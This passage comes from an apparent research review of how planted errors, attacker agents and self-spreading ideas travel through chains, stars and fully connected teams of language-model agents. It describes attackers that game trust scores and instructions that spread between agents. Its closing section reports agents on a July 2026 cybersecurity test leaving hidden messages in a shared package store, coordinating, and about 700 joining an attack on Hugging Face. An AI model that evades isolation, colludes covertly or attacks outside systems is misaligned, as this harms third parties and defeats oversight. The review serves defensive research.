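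Adding a second attacker to the fully connected team multiplied the loss by 2.7 on facts, 4.2 on commonsense questions and 4.5 on math. Under simple contagion, two attackers should at most double the loss from one, even if converted agents pass the wrong answer on, because some of the agents the second attacker reaches would have adopted it anyway. The team therefore behaved as complex contagion predicts, with some resistance to one attacker and much less to two. Chataigner and colleagues found the same general pattern with a different threshold. Their fully connected team resisted the bias until four of its five agents carried it.

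The evidence that larger teams are more vulnerable is weak. In the star architecture, accuracy on facts fell from 74.9% to 71.1% as the number of normal agents rose from seven to nine. But as the tree grew, its accuracy went from 78.2% to 83.9% and then 82.6%, so the largest tree did better than the smallest. Adding attackers did far more damage than adding normal agents.

These scores come from models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model would lose. Losses varied widely even among those models. With Claude 3 Haiku and one attacker, accuracy on facts fell from 76–79% to 29% in the chain and 9% in the star. The chain was still the safest architecture and the star the worst.

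Stereotypes hardly spread among the GPT-4o-mini agents, which judged statements such as "All men are terrible communicators." With one attacker, the normal agents rejected these statements almost every time in all five architectures. But Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from about 96% to about 70% in both the chain and the fully connected team. Rejecting an openly biased statement is also easier than predicting a stranger's income, where an agent can't check the answer and has plenty of weak evidence to reinterpret.

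### Why the two rankings conflict

Chataigner and colleagues found the chain among the worst architectures and Yu and colleagues found it the best, but they used "chain" to describe different systems.

| Design choice | Chataigner and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | A response replaced once | An attacker that argues in every exchange |
| Independent first answers | All agents in the fully connected and mesh networks, only the first to speak elsewhere | All agents in every architecture |
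| Answers per agent | One in the chain, three when fully connected | Ten |
| Main result counted | Changed decisions by each agent and by the whole system | Average accuracy of the normal agents |

In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, each agent after the first reads one response before forming its own answer and cannot revise that answer later. Every agent in Yu and colleagues' chain starts with its own answer and then talks to the neighbors on both sides. The attacker sits at one end and reaches only one agent directly, so the average includes four others that hear from it only through intermediaries.

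The two studies mostly agree on the star. Yu and colleagues put the attacker at the center, where a planted response also did the most damage in Chataigner and colleagues' star. Yu and colleagues' attacker therefore had the most damaging position in the star and the least damaging one in the chain, so their comparison of the two architectures is partly a comparison of positions.

Yu and colleagues' star also seems to have had extra links. The network statistics they report match a hub whose five edge agents also form a ring, which has ten two-way links, rather than a plain star, which has five. A wrong answer from the center could then reach an edge agent again through its two neighbors in the ring.

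Persistence helps explain why the studies found different effects from seeds at the edge. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, the central agent ignored up to three edge agents that each showed the bias once. When Yu and colleagues moved their attacker from the center to the edge, final accuracy on commonsense questions rose only from 53.5% to 55.5%. Over ten answers, the attacker at the edge had time to make up for its position, and the outer ring gave it more agents to influence.

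The effect of a faulty input also changes over time in the fully connected team. Chataigner and colleagues stopped after three decisions per agent, and by then the agents with replaced responses were already recovering. In the team that Yu and colleagues tested, accuracy on facts had fallen by 5.8 percentage points after three answers and by 13.7 after ten. A permanent attacker keeps renewing a faulty message that would fade if it were sent only once in a discussion among agents that mostly disagree with it.

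The outcome measure also favors full connection in Chataigner and colleagues' study, though it matters less than the other differences. Their fully connected and mesh teams voted, while Yu and colleagues averaged the agents' individual scores, so every converted agent affected the result.

Neither study varied these features separately. A direct test would keep five agents fully connected and vary whether they answer before reading anyone else and whether the faulty response appears once or in every round. Running the same four conditions in a chain would show how much of the difference between the architectures comes from how the agents are connected.

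### Links that carry corrections too

Removing links between agents can stop good information as well as bad. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents that answered exam questions. Messages ran in one direction, so each agent answered after the agents whose messages it read. The researchers started with every link this order allowed and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

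They first took 500 questions the team had answered correctly, instructed one agent to give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. They then took 500 questions the team had answered incorrectly and gave one agent the right answer. For each network, they divided each agent's effect by the square root of its degree, then averaged the results over the agents.

Wrong answers had the most influence in the fully connected network, and up to 19% less in the chain. Right answers also had the least influence in the chain, and 10.5% more in the fully connected network. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate density of connections, which let enough corrections through while blocking some errors.

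The 19% figure understates the difference between the networks because dividing by the square root of the degree lowers the score more in a dense network than in a sparse one. If degree counts both incoming and outgoing links, an agent's effect is multiplied by 0.45 in the fully connected network and by at least 0.71 in the chain. The share of final answers that flipped must then have been at least 1.9 times as high in the fully connected network as in the chain.

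Another experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests the opposite. They inserted adversarial instructions into one agent's prompt, this time using GPT-4o agents and a summarizer that read the discussion and gave the final answer. Simple networks such as the chain and the tree lost up to 11.8% of their performance, while a network that their software designed for each question lost only 1.2%, possibly because information in a chain has only one route, so one disrupted agent can cut off everything before it. The experiment on wrong answers averaged its results across agents, which could hide the effect of one very damaging position.

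Moderate density also had only a small advantage when nobody planted an error. Across six benchmarks, GPT-4o agents averaged 85.3% in a random network, 84.5% in a chain, 83.4% in a tree and 82.2% when fully connected, compared with 80.8% for a single agent. On grade-school math, the fully connected team scored 80.1%, below the single agent's 82.3%.

These experiments followed only the final answer, so they measure the damage a faulty agent can do and not the reach of its mistake.

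### One persuader or two

An opposing persuader changed the effect of network density in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). The study used five directed graphs from real Twitter networks, each with 18 to 42 agents. One agent tried to persuade the others of a policy statement, such as a ban on new gasoline cars by 2035. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second persuader argued the opposite. The agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

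After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked each of the other agents how much it agreed with the statement. They converted the model's probabilities for seven possible answers into a score from 0 to 1, and counted an agent as having moved toward the statement if its score rose by at least 0.10 over the run.

The densest graph had 65% of all possible links, compared with 10–26% in the other four. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

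| Persuaders | Agents that moved toward the statement, densest graph | Agents that moved toward the statement, other graphs |
|---|---|---|
| One, in favor | 22–52% | 69–83% |
| Two, on opposite sides | 49–68% | 37–55% |

Each agent's starting opinion depended on its closeness to the persuader, so nearly all the agents in the densest graph began in agreement with it. An agent that started at 0.9 had to reach 1.0 to count as having moved. This is a simpler explanation than the possibility that a lone persuader in a dense network may have to compete with many other voices, although such competition would fit the resistance of fully connected teams to a single planted response.

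With two persuaders, the starting opinions centered on neutral, so this problem mostly disappeared. The densest graph then showed more movement toward the statement. However, only one graph was dense, and it may have differed from the others in more than density.

The study also compared direct persuasion with relay by peers. An exposure was direct if an agent saw the persuader's own post, and relayed if another agent that leaned toward the persuader's side had passed the content on. With two persuaders, direct exposure moved agents toward the persuader who wrote the post in all four models. One post moved an agent by at most 0.007 on the scale from 0 to 1, but agents saw about 50 posts from each side. Over a run, these shifts added up to 0.16–0.26 toward the persuader in favor and 0.22–0.32 toward the one against.

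Relayed posts against the statement added only 0.015–0.053 over a run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one such post had about the same effect as a direct one, so their smaller total effect must come from agents seeing fewer of them. Relayed posts in favor had no consistent effect. In these small networks, a persuader's influence depended mostly on how many agents it reached directly, and the first persuader had the most followers by design.

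These figures are associations, because what an agent saw depended partly on what it and its peers had done before. The evidence that a lone persuader had an effect is weaker still. Most agents in the sparser graphs moved toward it, but neither direct nor relayed posts had a consistent effect. The study had no runs without a persuader, so some of that movement could have happened anyway.

The agents' opinions often changed, but as with the gender stereotypes, their messages showed little sign of it. Only 0.18% announced a reversal and 12.4% a softening.

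The table shows where the faulty input did the most and the least damage in each comparison. In the persuasion study, damage means the share of agents that moved toward the statement.

| Study | Faulty input | Outcome | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chataigner and colleagues | One or more responses replaced once | Decisions changed, Qwen3-8B | Chain and cycle; star if the center carries the bias | Fully connected and mesh; star if one to three edge agents carry the bias |
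| Chataigner and colleagues | Same | Gap between men and women in final decisions, Qwen3-8B | Chain | Mesh |
| Yu and colleagues | One persistent attacker | Loss of accuracy on facts and commonsense | Star with an outer ring, attacker at the center | Chain, attacker at one end |
| Yu and colleagues | One persistent attacker | Loss of accuracy on math | Little difference (3.5–4.9 points) | Little difference |
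| Yu and colleagues | Two persistent attackers | Loss of accuracy on facts | Star and fully connected, almost equal | Chain |
| Shen and colleagues | One agent told to answer wrongly | Final answer becomes wrong | Fully connected | Chain |
| Shen and colleagues | Adversarial instructions to one agent | Loss of performance | Simple networks such as chain and tree | Network designed for each question |
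| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | One persuader | Agents that moved toward the statement | Four sparser graphs | Densest graph |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | Two opposing persuaders | Agents that moved toward the statement | Densest graph | Four sparser graphs |

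## Chains: what survives repeated hand-offs

The chain was the best architecture in some of those comparisons and the worst in others, partly because it has two opposite effects. A trait must survive every hand-off to reach the last agent, so a long chain gives it many chances to disappear. But each agent reads only its predecessor's output, so it can't compare what it receives with what other agents say.

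### Ten hand-offs

If each hand-off passes the trait on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the trait survives *n* hand-offs with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Hand-offs | Survival at *p* = 0.9 | Survival at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

*p* must be about 0.93 for an even chance of surviving ten hand-offs. Real chains can reach such values. Xie and colleagues added an instruction to one agent's prompt to plant an error in four-agent chains in two software frameworks, MetaGPT and LangChain. The error reached 100% of the agents in MetaGPT and 89% in LangChain. In one of the two frameworks, later agents could also read work from earlier stages, so it wasn't a pure chain.

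The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every trait. Suppose instead that half of all planted errors always get through and the other half never do. The average *p* is still 0.5, but half of the errors survive ten hand-offs, not the 0.1% that the formula gives.

Facts in a news story follow a similar pattern. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word article about library renovations through chains of 100 agents running Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent had to share the important parts with the next. Of the 26 details tracked, an average of 8.8 (34%) survived. If every detail had the same *p*, that survival rate would imply a *p* of 0.989, and 81% of the details would remain after 20 hand-offs. Instead, most of the loss came in the first 20, and the number then settled at about nine. Names and places tended to persist, while hedges, quotations and attributions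 dropped out. Extrapolating from the first few hand-offs would therefore greatly overstate the loss later in a long chain.

### Brief meetings between agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea can keep spreading when agents meet only briefly and then lose the conversation. Each agent had its own isolated computer and exchanged messages with one other agent per session, with ten turns each. The software then wiped the agent's context and left only its files. These included a memory file, which started empty, and a file of standing instructions, which the software inserted into the agent's prompt at the start of every session. Agents could rewrite both.

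The researchers wrote an idea into the first agent's standing instructions and had that agent meet *N* new agents in separate, parallel sessions. After each session, a language model read the conversation and any files the new agent had changed. It counted the idea as adopted if the files reflected it and would probably lead the agent to pass it on in its next session. Only adopters continued to the next hop, where the researchers divided *N* new agents equally among them. For example, if two of ten agents adopted the idea, each then met five new ones. Tests of ideologies ran for up to 10 hops, and tests of ideas that prompt a specific action ran for up to 20.

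The share of fresh agents that adopt the idea estimates *p* at that hop. An adopter that meets *m* others converts *mp* of them on average, which is the reproduction number, so the idea tends to spread if *m* is larger than 1/*p*. That takes two meetings at *p* = 0.55 and six at *p* = 0.17. This calculation assumes that the other agents are as susceptible as the ones in the test and have not already adopted the idea.

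Each hop here has 20 parallel sessions, so an idea is lost only if all 20 fail to pass it on. At *p* = 0.55, the chance of that at any one hop is less than one in a million. Along a single line of agents, the same idea has only a 0.25% chance of surviving ten hand-offs. An idea can therefore be contagious enough to spread through a large network and still almost never reach the end of a ten-step pipeline with one agent per step.

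For the ideas that prompt an action, the researchers also recorded why transmission failed.

| Agent carrying the idea | Fresh agent adopted it | Carrier did not pass it on | Fresh agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent with the idea in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent with the idea only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

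After the first hop, many failures occurred because the carrier never effectively raised the idea. Agents that had stored it outside their standing instructions often overlooked or dismissed it when the next session began. But 88% of later carriers had it in their standing instructions.

These rates come mainly from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with ideas the researchers had selected because they spread well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the ideas even when they were in its instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 attempts to start a self-spreading idea, but no convincing case of one that kept spreading from agent to agent.

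### Spreading while the content changes

In the 10-hop tests of ideologies, a chain continued to the next hop as long as the current agent's files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the original ideology was gone. The researchers measured the ideology separately by asking adopters questions designed to bring it out. For some ideas, the ideology faded from hop to hop while the adoption rate held up. One idea about the moral standing of AI lost its position on rights and became a custom of agents acknowledging one another. Another began as advocacy for one country's dominance and ended as a remark about the software the agents ran on.

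A small extension of the hand-off formula accounts for changes in content. Suppose an agent passes an idea on with probability *s*, and the original content survives each retelling with probability *c*. How readily the idea spreads depends only on *s*, but the share of adopters at hop *n* that still hold the original version is *c*ⁿ. With *c* = 0.9, that share is only 35% at the tenth hop, regardless of *s*.

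Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two causes of this drift. Agents often resisted overwriting their default instructions, which encourage them to be helpful, so the ideology blended with those instructions. Agents also retold the idea in their own words, usually condensing it and often making it more acceptable to themselves.

Rewording also tends to push texts in particular directions. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that retold texts drifted toward "attractors", or typical values of properties such as toxicity and length. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts with different degrees of certainty all moved toward moderate confidence.

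A cautious claim can become firmer as agents pass it along. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes a medical finding that went from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present" over repeated paraphrases. A mistake that the first agent states tentatively can therefore be stated with confidence by the end of the chain.

When agents copy an idea almost verbatim instead of rewording it, *c* stays close to 1 and most of this drift is prevented. In the 20-hop tests, where agents usually copied the text exactly, all four ideas reached the end. For two of them, most surviving copies were identical to the original. The other two accumulated changes, and some altered versions spread better than the original in a later one-hop test. Since only versions that spread could continue, the experiment itself selected for more contagious ones.

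### Where an adoption does the most damage

A behavior adopted early in a chain can spread to more agents, but one adopted late is more likely to affect the final output. In a chain of 11 agents with *p* = 0.9, a seed in first place converts 5.9 others on average and has a 35% chance of converting the last agent, which produces the output. A seed in tenth place can convert only that last agent, but has a 90% chance of doing so. This fits the results of Chataigner and colleagues, whose planted response generally had more effect the closer it was to the final decision.

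In real pipelines, an early error can still cause the whole task to fail. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that most failures the pipeline couldn't recover from began with a flawed plan by the first agent. Such flaws were common on difficult tasks. GPT-4o made errors in 40% of its plans on one benchmark and 11% on another. Later agents also build on a plan instead of retelling it, which probably keeps *p* high.

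An error can pass through several steps before anyone notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors in 95 failed runs and found a median of five hops between the origin and the first symptom. In 90% of the failed runs from one system, Magentic-One, there was contradicting evidence that the agents didn't use. However, not every hop was a hand-off between agents, and a sample of failed runs leaves out errors that disappeared without causing a failure.

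Adding agents to a chain also creates more places for an error to start. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a chain of *d* agents where each errs independently with probability *V* and no later agent repairs a mistake. The chance of a wrong result is then 1 − (1 − *V*)ᵈ. With *V* = 5% and ten agents, that is 40%.

The table combines this formula with the hand-off calculation. Each agent makes the error on its own 5% of the time. Otherwise, if its predecessor has the error, the agent adopts it with probability *p*.

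| Agents in the chain | Error in the output, *p* = 0.5 | Error in the output, *p* = 0.9 | Error in the output, *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 40% |

A longer chain gives more protection against a trait planted at its head, but not against one that any agent can start.

If all the agents in a chain share a bias, each step can strengthen it. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) measured bias in chains and several other architectures. According to the summary in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), the bias grew as it passed from agent to agent, even in a chain that combined a reasoning model with a lightweight one.

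### Returning the result to the first agent

In Chataigner and colleagues' cycle, final decisions changed less than in the chain, regardless of where the planted response was, probably because the first agent usually had an independent decision to return to. A cycle could still do harm if the planted response comes from the first agent, because that agent also makes the final decision.

Sending work back for revision does not guarantee a fresh judgment either. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), agents that received criticism of their reports kept about 88% of the text and used about 56% more hedging words per 1,000 words. They tended to soften their claims without reconsidering the analysis. If a report carried a trait, this kind of revision would keep the trait and add qualifications. Ghafouri and Ferrara's results suggest that later hand-offs would then remove the qualifications.

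### Independent checks against the source

A chain contains a trait when *p* is low, many hand-offs remain, and agents can compare what they receive with their own evidence. It can pass the trait on intact when agents copy text unchanged or have only their predecessor's report to rely on.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measured the effect of a planted opinion when every agent could also read the evidence. Chains of three agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in the recall votes of 2025. All the agents read the same official evidence, but only the first also read ten social media comments, most of them in favor of recall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. The later agents moved partway back toward what the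 evidence implied, and they moved more when the judgment they received was further from it.

Most of the remaining influence came through the written reasons. When agents passed on only their judgment and their confidence in it, the average shift among later agents fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Agents also repeated their predecessor's judgment more often when both ran the same model (76% of the time) than when they ran different models (53%). Reading the messages would not have exposed the manipulation, because only 5% of the first agents' reasons restated a claim from the comments.

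The last agent in a chain has little protection against earlier agents' errors if it cannot see the source. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an attacker misled a worker, which then wrote a report for a final agent. All five models tested as the final agent inherited the error. When they also received the source, their error rate dropped to zero, although the workers were just as misled as before.

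An early check can catch errors while they are still easy to recognize. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false numbers in the output of the first agent in a four-agent financial pipeline. GPT-4o, which did not have the correct figures, flagged 72% of the false numbers at that point but only 51% in the final report. By then, other agents had turned the numbers into growth rates and written a narrative around them.

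Singh and Pawar then added automatic checks against the correct figures. Without checks, 61% of the false numbers reached the final report, compared with 58% with a single check at the end and 16% with checks at every hand-off. The difference is not due to timing alone, because the final check could only detect errors, while the hand-off checks also sent corrections to the next agent.

Several checks can also miss the same errors. If the three checks had missed errors independently, 11% of the false numbers would have passed all of them, but 23% did. The first check caught 75% and the other two raised the total only to 77%, so most of the benefit came from checking before the second agent used the numbers.

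Access to the original record also helps agents pass on what they have learned. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents explore small game worlds with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a 300-character note for the next. The chains learned less than a single agent that played eight times and kept its full history, mainly because each note summarized the one before. In the worlds where this loss was largest, notes of the same length recovered 70–82% of it when the writers could read the full record of earlier games. Without that record, a chain can lose a correction as easily as an error, especially if the evidence for the correction is spread over several games.

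These checks fail when the error is in the source itself. Yu, Lu and colleagues planted errors in six kinds of multi-agent system, including a sequential one (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026). An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2–4 percentage points on average, compared with 16–27 points for an error in the input that all the agents shared.

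## Hub-and-spoke systems: adoption at the center and at the edge

An agent at the edge of a star, much like an agent in a chain, reads only one other agent, so it has little to compare that agent's work with. Because every edge agent reads the center, a trait that starts there reaches all of them directly. A trait that starts at the edge must first be adopted by the center, which also reads several reports without it. When Chataigner and colleagues planted responses, one at the center changed about a quarter of the decisions at the edge, but up to three at the edge barely changed the center's decisions.

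### Averaging opinions in a star

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this difference with a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. An agent's belief in an answer is a number from 0 to 1. After each round of discussion, its new belief is a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it reads. In a star, this gives two rules:

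Center: *C*′ = *γC*₀ + (1 − *γ*)[*αC* + (1 − *α*)*M*]

Edge: *E*′ = *γE*₀ + (1 − *γ*)[*αE* + (1 − *α*)*C*]

*C*₀, *C* and *C*′ are the center's initial, current and next-round beliefs, and *E*₀, *E* and *E*′ are the same for an edge agent. *M* is the edge agents' average belief, weighted by the attention the center pays to each agent. Stubbornness, *γ*, is the weight an agent gives to its initial belief in every round, so an agent with *γ* = 1 never changes its mind. A share *α* of the remaining weight goes to the agent's current belief, and the rest goes to the beliefs of the agents it reads.

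Suppose one of six agents is certain of a wrong answer and never changes its belief. The other five start with a belief of 0 in that answer. They have *γ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.5, so each agent's new belief is 20% its initial belief, 40% its current belief and 40% what it reads.

If the agent that is certain of the wrong answer is at the center, every edge agent's belief in that answer rises to 40% after one round, 56% after two and 62% after three, and settles at 67%. If it is at the edge and the center pays equal attention to all five edge agents, the center reads an average belief of 20%, so its belief rises to 8% in the first round. The other edge agents hear of the answer only through the center, and their low beliefs slow the rise in the center's belief.

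| Position of the certain agent | Final belief of the others in the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Center of the star | 67% |
| Fully connected team | 29% |
| Edge of the star | 21% for the center, 14% for the other edge agents |

If agents give the wrong answer once their belief in it passes 50%, the seed converts everyone when it is at the center and nobody when it is at the edge. The gap widens in a larger team. In a star of 21 agents, a seed at the center still brings the others' belief in the wrong answer to 67%, but a seed at the edge brings the center's to only 6%.

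Protection against a seed at the edge depends on how the center divides its attention. In the team of six, the center's belief passes 50% if the seed gets more than 62.5% of that attention. This could easily happen, because an orchestrator often gives each worker a different part of the task and receives only one report on each part. If the center gave all its attention to the seed's report, it would settle at 67% and the other edge agents at 44%.

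Protection also disappears if the other agents have no stubbornness, because they all eventually agree with the agent that never changes, wherever it is. The star then only delays the spread from a seed at the edge. With *α* still at 0.5 and equal attention, the edge agents pass 50% after two rounds if the seed is at the center and after 14 rounds if it is at the edge.

A seed whose belief can change has less influence than a stubborn one, but it still has more influence at the center than at the edge. If no agent is stubborn, the team settles on a weighted average of the initial beliefs. When all agents have the same *α*, the center's initial belief gets half the weight and the edge agents' beliefs share the other half, so in a team of six the center's belief has five times the weight of any one edge agent's.

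### Attacks from the center and from the edge

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. The six agents on each team first answered alone, then exchanged messages for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the others.

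To separate the attack's effect from ordinary mistakes, the researchers counted only questions that all the honest agents got right at the end of a run without an attacker. They measured the attack's success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It averaged 65% with the attacker at the center of a star, 33% in a fully connected team and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The model predicts this order. Yu and colleagues had found little difference between the center and the edge on commonsense questions, possibly because the edge agents in their star also seem to have been connected in a ring.

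The agents only reported how likely they considered each option, and the researchers fitted the averaging model to those numbers afterwards. It explained 85–98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted only to the beliefs up to round seven, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds. This forecast was fairly easy because beliefs usually settled within ten rounds.

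Going from four agents to eight generally made attacks less successful, and it helped somewhat even when the attacker was at the center. This result doesn't fit the equations, because in the model an edge agent reads only the center, so additional edge agents can't protect it.

In an experiment with trust scores, an agent gained influence without a central position. The software scored agents by their accuracy on ten warm-up questions, showed the scores next to their messages, and told the agents to follow the most trusted peers. This reduced the success of an ordinary attacker in all five models tested. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions honestly earned a high score and then used it to influence the others. Averaged over the three positions, it succeeded 95% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 9% for an ordinary attacker in teams without scores. With GPT-5 mini,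 the rates were 83% and 19%. In the model's terms, the scores gave the attacker most of the other agents' attention, which made it a hub in any architecture.

### The center's own judgment

A center that filters out errors from the edge can still make errors of its own. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, gave teams of seven agents 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. In the star layout, six agents judged each claim alone and sent the center their answer, confidence and a short reason. The center then gave its own answer, and a formula combined all seven into a final decision.

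The formula worked best when it gave the center's answer most, but not all, of the weight. With GPT-3.5, the final decision was right 67% of the time when the formula ignored the center's answer, 80% when the center's weight was 0.75, and 75% when only the center's answer counted. A center that partly resists the other agents' answers may therefore be useful even when there is no attack.

Better agents at the edge did not fully make up for a weaker center. Accuracy was 82% with GPT-4o at the center and GPT-3.5 running half of the other agents, and 77% with the two models swapped. The center also agreed more often with agents running its own model. A GPT-3.5 center agreed with GPT-3.5 agents 81% of the time, but with the more accurate GPT-4o agents only 69%. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward familiar reasoning. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they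 would agree more often even if the center ignored every report.

Han and colleagues compared these central decisions with distributed ones, in which agents exchanged judgments with their neighbors for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4o and a self-weight of 0.75, accuracy was 79% when each agent had two neighbors and 85% when it had six, compared with 82% in the star. The denser groups agreed after an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1, and sometimes agreed on a wrong answer with high confidence. The standard errors could be as large as 9 percentage points, so the differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

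The star network in this study ran for only one round, and the edge agents sent reports to the center but never read its decision. The experiment therefore measured how well a center filters what it receives, but not how readily its errors spread to the edge.

### Agents that never change, in networks with many hubs

The experiments described so far had at most eight agents. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Calling a language model for every decision would have cost too much, so they used policies that an earlier study had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy is a table that gives the model's probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory of its last five interactions.

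The simulated agents played the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose a word, such as "tall" or "short", and both score if the words match. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population, but pairs that keep trying to match usually produce it.

To measure critical mass, the researchers started with 10,000 agents that all used one word, then replaced some with agents that always used another. The critical mass was the smallest share of these replacements that overturned the established word in at least half of 200 runs. In the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, agents had 8.6 neighbors on average. About half had four or five, while the best-connected 2.5% had 36 to 100.

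| Position of the agents that never change | Median critical mass | Share of all conversation places they fill |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | about 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | about 17% |

The last column follows from the number of neighbors these agents have. The simulation repeatedly picked a random link and had its two agents interact, so an agent with 50 neighbors took part ten times as often as one with five. Each interaction has two places, and the unchanging agents had to fill about a sixth of all places to overturn the convention, whatever their position in the network. On a more even network, the same calculation gives about 13% for all three positions. Overturning a convention from the hubs therefore takes fewer unchanging agents, mainly because hubs take part in so many interactions.

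How agreement first formed supports this explanation. Hubs usually reached a given rate of successful matches slightly before agents with few neighbors, but typically needed about eight times as many interactions to do so. The hubs' lead at an 80% success rate hardly changed when the researchers reshuffled all the links before every interaction, giving each agent new neighbors but the same number of them.

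Results varied widely around the medians, depending on the model and the word. In six cases with Llama, between 1 and 32 of the 10,000 agents were enough to overturn a word. In 27 cases across the models, the critical mass was at least 95%. The three positions still ranked in the same order in every case, apart from ties.

### One orchestrator is a more extreme hub

These networks are only an analogy for a system with a single orchestrator. Even the best-connected simulated agent had links to at most 1% of the population, and a critical mass of 2.6% means 260 such agents. An orchestrator communicates with every other agent and takes part in every exchange. If one simulated hub keeps choosing the wrong word, its neighbors can still meet other agents and agree with them, but the edge agents of a star can interact only with the orchestrator.

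Another difference is that agents in the naming game are equals trying to match words, whereas an orchestrator assigns work and judges the results, and its workers usually have instructions to follow it. The ranking of the positions probably carries over to a star network, but the percentages don't.

Passaro and colleagues also found that most networks were easier to overturn than a fully mixed population, where any agent can meet any other. The table shows the median critical mass of unchanging agents, placed at random, needed to overturn the word that wins in a fully mixed population.

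| Model | Four neighbors each | Most uneven network | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 26% | 24% |

A committed minority could overturn the more favored word most easily in the sparsest network for GPT-4o and Phi-4, but that network was the hardest to overturn for Llama. When the minority tried to overturn the less favored word, the sparsest network was again the easiest for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and also for QwQ. A safety test that lets every agent meet every other would therefore often overestimate how well a real network resists a committed minority, though not for every model.

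Agents in sparse networks also took longer to agree. With four neighbors per agent, QwQ populations took 1.3 to 12 times as long as fully mixed ones, depending on the words. With 16 neighbors, they took at most 1.8 times as long. The number of links can therefore have different effects on how much time there is to notice a spreading convention and how hard the convention is to overturn.

### A shared file as the center

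A file that every agent can read and write is a hub, even if the system's diagram shows no central agent. The main protection an orchestrator provides as a hub is that it may reject a worker's idea, or mention it in one line among other reports. A shared file lacks this protection because it keeps the worker's exact words where every other agent can read them.

In a percolation model of a 15-agent star where each link passes on a trait half the time, a seed at the edge leads to 4.75 adopters on average, including the seed, because the center must adopt before the trait can reach the other agents. If the seed instead writes to a file that everyone reads, and each reader adopts half the time, it converts seven of the 14 others on average. If those seven also write to the file, nearly the whole team adopts, as in a fully connected system. Vaid's agents were this responsive when a shared record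 showed them a single cheater.

A system with an orchestrator and isolated workers is a true star only if the workers share no folder, code branch or cache. A shared file links the workers to each other, though a worker may overlook an entry in a long file, which would weaken the link.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all reach the same store of software packages, and some began leaving messages for one another there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted. By July 13, five days later, about 1,200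 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The board also developed central agents, one of which sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to it, often through other agents. Yet this coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Another agent found a way in and posted it, and a third confirmed that it worked. Participation among the agents then active on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. A discovery by an agent with no special position could spread this quickly because nobody had to approve or forward it.

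Agents also used the board to restrain one another, though rarely. One agent asked on the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan.

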